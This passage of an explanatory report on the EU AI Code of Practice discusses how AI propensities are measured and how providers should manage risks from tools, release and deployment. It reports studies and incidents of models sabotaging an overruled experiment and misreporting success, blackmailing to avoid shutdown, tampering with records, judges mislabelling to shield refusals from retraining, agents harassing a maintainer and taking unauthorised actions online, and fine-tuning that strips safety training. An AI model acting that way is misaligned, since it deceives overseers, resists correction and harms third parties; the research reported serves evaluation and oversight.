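Signatories have to report on propensities however this dispute ends. The Model Report must describe the model's propensities in general terms, and how those of future versions may differ. The Code lists a material change in propensities as one example of a reason to update the report.

The dispute matters more when a signatory decides whether a risk outside the four named ones is systemic. The signatory must consider all ten propensities, but it might conclude that its model's bias creates no systemic risk because older models do just as much harm in the same settings. It would need evidence for that comparison and a record of the decision, which the AI Office can request. It can't use the same argument to exclude loss of control, which every signatory must assess.

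The signatory would still have to report serious incidents despite that conclusion. If its model's bias led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the signatory would normally have to send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning that the model was involved.

Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, ties the presumption of conformity to European harmonised standards, but Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from it by following the Code.

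A provider that hasn't signed the Code hasn't committed to considering the ten entries or submitting a model specification. It still has to assess the sources of systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b) and show the Commission that its alternative method is adequate. It could read Article 3(65) narrowly to leave out ordinary bias and hallucination. Leaving out tendencies altogether would be much harder to defend, because a provider can't sensibly judge whether people might lose control of a model without examining how it behaves when someone tries to correct it or switch it off.

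## How are propensities measured, and what has been found?

A propensity is the rate at which a model behaves in a certain way across a set of situations, so the result depends largely on which situations evaluators choose. Evaluators need to see a model break into a test server only once to know that it can, but if they see it lie to a customer once, they know very little about its tendency to lie, because it might lie in half of its conversations or in one in a million.

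Suppose the hospital purchasing model skips a legally required tender in 40% of cases where the usual supplier has run out, and in 0.1% of all other cases. A test with equal numbers of the two kinds of case would give a rate of about 20%. In a hospital where shortages affect one order in 1,000, the rate would be about 0.14%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one helps evaluators identify what triggers the behaviour, while the lower one is better for predicting harm. Nobody can calculate the lower rate without knowing how often shortages happen.

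Tendencies are also awkward to score because a model can have too little of one as well as too much. A purchasing model that avoids every risk never tries a cheaper supplier, and a reckless one buys from a fraudster. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore replace the rising curve that researchers use for abilities with a hill:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

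Here *θ* is the model's level of the propensity, *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest levels the task tolerates, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success falls outside those limits. The function *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *A* scales the curve's maximum to 1. If a task has no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for an ability.

In tests on six model families, propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. The researchers had deliberately shifted the models' propensities in one direction or the other and made the tasks easy. Their method can therefore detect an induced tendency, but detecting an unsuspected one is harder.

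### Rare behaviour

If a model shows a behaviour with probability *p* in each run, the chance that a test of *n* independent runs misses it completely is (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000, that gives:

| Test runs | Chance of never seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

A model that handles a million similar conversations a day would meanwhile show the behaviour about 100 times a day.

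*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) looked for such behaviour in five fairly small models, using 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

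Counting requests with at least one harmful answer magnifies the errors of the judge, a separate model that scores the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 18% with the same judge, so most of Llama's 74% is probably not due to judge error, unless the judge is much worse at scoring Llama's answers.

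Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a statistical shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, collect answers from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

For each answer *x*, *h(x)* is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 if not, *p(x)* is the probability that the original model would write it, and *q(x)* is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which providers have and outside testers often lack.

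Even a precise estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still use estimates for a set of requests to predict average and worst-case harm on new ones, which is closer to what a provider needs before a release.

### Scenario tests

To measure tendencies such as deception or resistance to control, evaluators usually write a fictional situation in which misbehaving would serve some purpose, let the model act, and read what it did. In Anthropic's best-known scenarios, from 2025, models sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The company has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new failures in 14 models. They used Petri,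 a tool in which one AI model simulates a situation for the model being tested. They ran each model 20 times per scenario, and another model, GPT-5.5, classified the results.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the approved input data with zeros, so that the training job finished normally but had no effect. It reported success and admitted the change only when the lead asked specific questions.

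In another scenario, the founder of a failed startup has the model tidy the company's files, which show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often the model altered or created records in a way that could hide evidence against him. The table gives results for some of the models they ran in both scenarios.

| Model | Secret sabotage of the experiment | Open but unauthorised interference | Tampering with company records |
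|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A provider would worry most about Gemini 3.1 Pro if it ran only the first scenario, and about DeepSeek V4 if it ran only the second. A general "misalignment" score would hide this difference.

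GPT-5.5 also failed in opposite directions. In some runs it was too obedient and helped the founder cover up the payment. In another it was too independent and sent investors a warning from his laptop after he had told it to stop. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' hill describes this kind of two-sided problem. Lynch and colleagues think the model should have refused to help any further.

These rates are rough. By the researchers' statistical method, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 34% to 74%, and zero out of 20 with a rate of up to 16%. They also developed the sabotage scenario partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might have failed just as often in a scenario tailored to them. Gemini suggested in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference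 to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

### Pressure and presentation

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how 12 models behaved under pressure in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and biological and chemical security. Each scenario gives the model a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one that its instructions forbid. Using the forbidden tool takes no skill, so a model's choice reflects its tendency more than its ability.

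The safe tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things like a deadline, a budget or its own replacement. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. The average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same without pressure, at 3.6% and 3.7%, but under pressure they scored 12.2% and 77.8%.

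Renaming forbidden tools to sound harmless, for example from `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still warned it about the consequences of using them. When asked directly, the models recognised in over 99% of cases on average that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, so a provider can't measure its model's tendency to use such tools by questioning it.

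The design probably exaggerates the effect of pressure. A model under pressure gets up to 13 rounds to use the forbidden tool, versus one in the baseline, and it learns over those rounds that the safe tool never works. Pressure still seems to matter, because some models made over 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message. The 12 models tested are now old, so the study is more useful for designing tests than for predicting how current models behave.

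Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 94 cases where it could preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. They changed only how they presented the dilemma.

| How the model met the dilemma | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| All facts in one prompt; it describes its next action | 47.8% |
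| All facts in one prompt; it chooses one of five tools | 73.8% |
| A mailbox with the messages open; the prompt states that only the harmful action will preserve the goal | 45.3% |
| The same open mailbox; it has to work out what would preserve the goal | 25.4% |
| A mailbox in which it also has to find the messages | 2.8% |

The last figure looks reassuring until one separates two things that can make it low:

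rate of harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the hardest mailbox, 84% of runs ended without the model either taking the harmful action or refusing it. Among the remaining 16%, about one decision in six was harmful. The overall rate of harmful action was therefore low mainly because most runs ended without a decision. A more capable model with the same tendency might do more harm if it found the messages every time. The experiment used one older model, and when an author checked 30 of these runs, he agreed with the judge's classification in only 25. For any model, it would still be worth reporting both the share of runs that reach a decision and the share of those decisions that are harmful, because a provider that sees only the overall rate could mistake a model's confusion for restraint.

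### How further training changes a model's tendencies

A measurement of a model's propensities applies only to the version tested, because further training can change them. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning, or further training, on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

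It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is hard to reconcile with the strong effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the studies may have used different training data and criteria. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

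Emergent misalignment also varies in kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight behaviours separately, before and after fine-tuning, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's behaviour. Customers who fine-tune a model after its release may give it tendencies that the provider could not have measured in earlier tests.

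### Hallucination, bias and reliability

The more ordinary propensities in the Code are easier to test because evaluators can often check the result against a known answer. They can test for hallucination by asking factual questions and counting confident false answers, and for bias by submitting the same job application under two names and comparing the decisions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite benchmarks for social bias from as early as 2020 and a 2023 benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

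They criticise such tests for reducing behaviour to a single number that depends on the mix of questions, for examining what a model would do when nothing is at stake, and for failing to separate tendency from ability. Hallucination shows the last problem clearly. A model that names the wrong capital of Mongolia may lack the knowledge, or it may tend to guess when it should admit ignorance. Better training data might fix the lack of knowledge but not the tendency to guess. Evaluators can separate the two with questions the model cannot answer, such as the title of an unpublished book, where any confident answer is a guess.

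Measuring reliability requires running a model on the same task several times. If the model succeeds in some runs and fails in others, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks, that is evidence of unreliability. A task it fails every time is probably beyond its ability.

These tests still depend on the choice of questions, and they can also miss rare errors. But people disagree much less about whether a safety certificate exists than about whether a model was scheming.

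### Collusion and mis-coordination

PropensityBench includes 25 scenarios on "undesirable coordination" with other AI systems. As in the rest of the benchmark, one model chooses between simulated tools, so the scenarios test its willingness to coordinate but not whether two real models would succeed in coordinating.

Lynch and colleagues tested something closer to the practical danger that a model used to check another model might cover for it. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, for example to help run a surveillance system. The judges had to label whether Claude had complied, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers then changed what they told the judges about how the labels would be used.

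When the prompt stated that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead stated that the wrong label would do this, the rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. When given an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges used it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time under the first prompt.

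The judge and the model it graded had no contact, so this isn't collusion by agreement, but the effect is much the same for a company that relies on the labels. Judges from other developers gave the wrong label far less often, between 1% and 14% of the time in the first condition. They may not be more honest in general, because the researchers chose refusals that concerned issues Claude models often treat as morally important.

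Mis-coordination can occur only when at least two models act at once, as when the two hospitals' models keep outbidding each other for masks. Neither PropensityBench nor Lynch and colleagues' scenarios test for this. A provider that wants to measure it would have to run several copies of its model together, preferably alongside other companies' models.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

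Summerfield and his co-authors, all at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in the newer work: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and language that attributes human mental states to models. In one well-known experiment, researchers instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so if it disabled an oversight mechanism, it may have been following instructions. Summerfield and his co-authors want better methods because they take the possibility of scheming seriously.

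Later studies answer some of these objections better than others. Lynch and colleagues published rates, margins of error and their transcripts, but they still searched for failures and presented the clearest ones. Their labelling experiment answers the complaint about controls well, because it changed the stated consequences while keeping the transcripts to be labelled and the correct label the same. The harmless training sets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* serve a similar purpose.

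The objection to mentalistic language matters less for the Code than for the science, because the Code defines deception by its effect. The cause of the behaviour still matters when a provider tries to fix it. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to notice harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and proceeds anyway. They rely partly on the model's written reasoning to tell the two apart, but that reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

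The complaint that scenarios are contrived is the hardest to answer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an AI model, also says that realistic benchmarks for propensities are difficult to develop. A contrived scenario can still show that a behaviour is possible, or whether a new version of a model does better than the last one under the same conditions, but not how often the behaviour will occur in use. Providers shouldn't present the results as estimates of that frequency.

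### Behaviour outside simulations

Incidents in 2026 weakened the argument that such behaviour occurs only in artificial stories. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind. As in the blackmail scenarios, a model put pressure on a person who stood in its way. However, this is only one incident, and Summerfield and colleagues criticise reliance on anecdotes.

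Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems while taking tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth among transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. That incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

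Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. If that were the true rate, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the behaviour about 98% of the time. But the true rate could be higher or lower, because the search may have missed other cases and nobody outside the company knows how many of the transcripts included a real opportunity for Claude to break in.

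## Which sources lie outside the model, and what must its provider do about them?

Whether a model gets a real opportunity to do harm depends largely on its surroundings. Features of those surroundings make up most of the third list in Appendix 1.3, where Samwald and colleagues name 13 affordances and other sources of risk. The list doesn't specify who is responsible for each entry. The table below sorts the entries by who mainly controls them when a provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it.

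| Who mainly controls it | Entry in the Code | What the model's provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | release and distribution strategies | decide who gets access, and when |
| The provider | vulnerability to model exfiltration | guard the model's files against theft and leaks |
| The provider | lack of appropriate infrastructure security | protect its servers and buildings |
| The provider, through the model's design | vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | build safeguards that withstand attack |
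| The provider, through the model's design | lack of explainability or transparency | make the model's reasoning easier to check |
| The provider and its customers | access to tools, computing power or physical systems | limit the tools it supplies, and test with those that customers add |
| The provider and its customers | scalability | cap the speed and number of requests |
| The provider and its customers | number of business users and end-users | expand access in stages |
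| Customers and users | level of human oversight | supply approval controls and instructions |
| Customers and users | inappropriate use | set terms of use and enforce them |
| Nobody in particular | interactions with other AI models or systems | test several systems together |
| Nobody in particular | offence-defence balance | let defenders use the model first |
| Nobody in particular | vulnerability of the environment affected | restrict uses where a failure would do most damage |

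Two of these entries, easily removed guardrails and reasoning that nobody can follow, describe the model itself and apply wherever it runs. They still belong here because the list also covers a model's properties.

The offence-defence balance is the extent to which a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The Code includes in it the number of people who might want to misuse the model, and their ability and motivation. For example, a model that finds software flaws can make hospitals safer or less safe, depending on whether their technicians or criminals use it first.

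### Tools, memory and computing power

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published when the model launched in September 2026, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize used the same model for both scores but connected it to the games through different harnesses (also called scaffolds).

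With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, so comparing the harnesses at the same level is fairer.

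| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The better runs also cost less, so extra computing power can't explain the gap. Astra probably did better because it no longer had to work things out again after every move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in one harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the other by 34 percentage points. TNW also admits that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

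OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two memory settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the finding. A provider could therefore badly underestimate dangerous capabilities if it tested for them with a simpler harness than its customers use.

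ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Code's list of affordances suggests that a provider should likewise consider the risk from a model and its tools together.

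Internet access had more serious consequences in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the Institute ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the actions included sending people malicious files and planting hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding tools. According to the Institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the Institute knew of no real-world harm.

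The Institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safety filters, so the agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment. Without a connection, no agent could have contacted anyone outside, whatever its tendencies. But the harmful behaviour also required a model inclined to use that access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the remaining five models took none.

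The results are a poor guide to how often customers' agents will do this. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither model is commercially available in the configuration the Institute tested. But the results do show what a provider's decisions about filters and internet access can prevent.

### When anyone can download the model

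A provider's release strategy also affects who controls many of the other sources. Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, connect it to any tools and retrain it. The provider can no longer filter or limit their requests, or cut off their access. Whoever holds a copy takes over the provider's share of control over tools, scalability and user numbers shown in the table above.

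The remaining safeguards are inside the model, and the most common one, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 retraining an open model from Meta, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. Customers can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on narrow data sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks.

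Safeguards last longer if the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a search tool might restore some of what the provider had left out. It is also uncertain how well this filtering works for the much larger models that the Code covers.

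Under Measure 5.1, signatories' safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. Refusals that someone can remove for $200 would be hard to defend as the main safeguard of an open model with dangerous capabilities. One of the measure's examples of a mitigation is keeping the weights private at first, while the provider learns how people use the model.

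The Code's security commitment applies only until the provider publishes the model's weights, because anyone can download them after that. The commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with public weights. This exemption makes sense for a private model that is worse at everything, but it is less clear whether it should cover one that is worse overall and better at, say, designing toxins. The rule that signatories interpret the Code in light of its purpose suggests that such a model should stay protected.

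### Why the number of users matters

Even thousands of clean tests can miss a rare failure. Setting the chance of missing it at 5% gives a useful approximation of how common the failure could still be:

highest failure rate compatible with *n* clean tests ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could therefore be about three in 10,000. At that rate, a purchasing model that handles 100 orders a day for one hospital would place about one bad order a month. If it handled 10 million orders a day across all its customers, it would place 3,000 bad ones a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real orders, which is often optimistic.

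An assessment can therefore become outdated because a product sells well, even if the model hasn't changed. The Code accounts for this by listing user access as one way to define the trigger points for additional light tests.

Users of the same model may also suffer the same failure at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1% chance of ordering masks from a fraudulent supplier on any given day. If their purchasing systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or practically zero. If all ten use one model, and one convincing fake website is enough to fool it, the chance could be close to 1%. The average number of bad orders is the same either way, but a whole region is likely to run out of masks only in the second case.

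The number of users is especially relevant to systemic risk because such a risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. But the number is hard to establish. A provider may have 50 business customers whose products reach 50 million people, and the Code's entry covers both groups. The provider can count requests to its own servers, but it may not know how many people they come from. If it has published the weights, it also can't count requests to copies that others run.

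### Many AI systems at once

Researchers have measured much less about how AI systems interact. One of the clearer results comes from an economics paper, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which agents built on language models set prices in simulated markets. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, and seemingly innocuous changes to the wording of their instructions could substantially affect those prices.

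Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this, because the price depended on how its rivals responded. The finding also makes it harder to say who is responsible, because a model's provider doesn't write a shop's pricing instructions, and the shop probably doesn't know that a harmless-looking phrase can raise prices.

Interaction between systems can also be useful. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with another AI agent added as "CEO". The results in Anthropic's offices were better, but the company had also improved the models, so it is unclear how much the second agent contributed.

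AI systems can affect one another even if they never run at the same time. Scientific American reports that some agents in the July tests left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. A provider that resets its model after every test might therefore miss this influence, because the traces are on other people's computers.

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include ways for models to identify themselves, specialised communication protocols for agents, and tools for monitoring incidents. A provider can adopt these for its own agents, but it can't require other companies to use them, and they will work much less well if other companies' agents don't.

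### What can a provider fairly be held to?

The provider of the hospital's purchasing model doesn't decide whether anyone at the hospital checks the orders. It seems unfair to blame the provider if nobody does, unless it advertised the model as able to work unsupervised. In that case, it could have foreseen that the hospital might not check.

One objection to making providers assess such things is that context can't be assessed at the level of a model. Hugging Face made this complaint about the first draft. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents. They think rules built around a particular model or system will probably fail to address risks that arise when people use agents in real settings. Several companies share responsibility for an agent, and none has all the relevant information. The model's provider may not know which tools a customer has connected, and the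 customer may not know the model's weaknesses.

The Code limits the provider's task by bringing the surrounding software and computing power into the assessment only "as reasonably foreseeable" (Recital (b)). It includes them because they influence the model's effects, and Astra's scores are good evidence that they do.

Appendix 3.2 turns the principle into a more definite commitment. When signatories test a model, they must at least match the context in which they expect people to use it, for instance by giving it equivalent tools and scaffolding. Two kinds of information determine what to expect:

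- AI systems into which someone plans, or is considering, to integrate the model.
- AI systems that already use similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't exclude a similar use of its own model.

A provider might intend its new model only for drafting letters but know that hospitals have connected a rival's similar model to their payment systems. It would then have to test its own model with payment tools too, unless it could exclude that use. A provider that sells general access over the internet can rarely exclude it.

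Signatories must also gather information that isn't tied to their own model, by methods such as web searches, market analyses and reviews of past incidents. This makes it harder to use the words "if such integrations are known" to excuse ignorance. A provider that overlooked a widely reported use of its competitors' models, for example, would have difficulty explaining why it didn't know.

The appendix also commits signatories to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenarios the signatories have developed. If criminals could plausibly fine-tune the model or write better scaffolding for it, its evaluators must do so at least as well. A provider therefore can't test the model only as customers who follow the terms of use would use it.

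Foreseeable use is a reasonable standard because it covers kinds of situations rather than every detail. Anthropic could not have been expected to predict that Wall Street Journal journalists would get its vending machine to order live fish. But it could easily have predicted that customers would try to talk a shopkeeper into giving things away, as its own employees had already done. It could therefore have run a test with pushy customers.

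The objection from Gardhouse and colleagues is stronger where harm depends on facts that only the customer has, such as how many staff are on duty to check orders. The customer is then better placed to address the risk, but the AI Act does little so far to require it to. Most of the Act's substantive obligations for AI systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk, which many agents are not, and the EU has postponed these obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a model's provider may be the only company in the chain with a duty under the Act to assess such a risk. That is a practical reason to expect more of providers for now, though it doesn't make the arrangement fair.

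A provider can be expected to estimate the danger from sources that nobody controls and choose its own actions accordingly. It can't modernise the software of every hospital in Europe, but it can give vetted security teams early access to a model that finds software flaws, and wait for them to fix the worst ones before releasing it to everyone else. Measure 5.1's examples of mitigations include limiting access to vetted users and offering tools that help others reduce the risk.

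Deciding which uses are foreseeable still takes a lot of judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers take positions on matters such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

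The Code already requires some of this from signatories. In their Model Reports, they must explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A provider that assumed a human would approve every payment would have to tell the AI Office. A hospital relying on the model might never find out, which is a good reason to make more of these assumptions public.

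### Monitoring and withdrawal after release

A provider that guesses wrongly about how its model will be used can correct the mistake later. Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a model while it is on the market to gather information about its capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. It also mentions watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use, which a provider can do even after publishing the weights.

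Signatories that build their own products on a model must monitor it inside those products. Outsiders may also discover uses that the provider did not think to test. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt from giving this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

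Usage records can show that a hospital's model placed 400 orders overnight, but not whether a person reviewed them in the morning or whether the masks arrived. The provider depends on its customers to tell it these things. Signatories recognise in the Code's recitals that cooperating with the companies that build on their models may involve agreements to share such information.

The AI Office discussed the subject on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce. The Code's signatories set up this group to help apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office explained how analysing real-world use can complement tests from before release, support monitoring after release and contribute to risk assessments. Measure 3.5 has contained a commitment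 to monitoring since July 2025, so Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade press, overstates the change when it describes a shift from a single snapshot to continuous observation. The meeting is better evidence of what the AI Office may look for when it checks whether signatories have kept that commitment.

The meeting also discussed competitors' behaviour, which no provider controls. Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a rival releases a potentially unsafe model. The company might then go ahead with something it would otherwise hold back, reasoning that its own model adds little to the danger. The AI Office said that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This caution is justified, because providers could otherwise each cite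 the others' releases as a reason to lower their own standards in turn.

Measure 4.2 makes no exception for what competitors do. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so a provider could apply a marginal-risk clause only through its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risks aren't acceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon won't be, signatories must act before they continue. They must hold the model back, restrict it through licences or terms of use, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and they must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

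These powers are the best reason to hold a provider responsible for a setting it doesn't run. It can't make a hospital check its orders, but it can require human approval for large payments and cut off customers who bypass that requirement. A provider that has published the weights can stop distributing them and change the licence for future versions, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Before publishing, it therefore has to consider how the model might later be used, including by people who will ignore the licence.

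## Can capabilities, propensities and affordances be separated?

The Code's three lists overlap. Samwald and colleagues list deception as both a capability and a propensity, and they split tools, physical systems and autonomy between the capabilities and the list of affordances and other sources.

These splits make sense because each half can exist without the other. Other entries are harder to divide:

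- **Evading oversight** is on the list of capabilities, but nobody can tell whether a model has this one without specifying the oversight. A model that gets a false invoice past a tired clerk might not get it past an auditor.
- **Lack of performance reliability** is on the list of propensities, although someone who gets half their sums wrong arguably can't do sums very well.
- **Inappropriate use** is on the third list, but a provider can't recognise it without considering the model's capabilities and propensities.

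The Glossary makes the three even harder to separate, because it describes elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. This suits capabilities, because evaluators want to know the most a model can do. Enhancing an affordance presumably means giving the model better tools for the test to see what it can do with them. Enhancing a propensity is odder, because evaluators who push a model until it lies learn how easily someone could make it lie, but not how often it lies to ordinary customers.

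### What does it mean for a model to be able to do something?

One traditional answer in philosophy, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910, is conditional: a person can swim if she would swim if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this answer to AI models. Their definition is roughly:

a model can do a task = there are some conditions in which, if it tries to do the task, it reliably succeeds

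The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing each word of the output, and any scaffolding.

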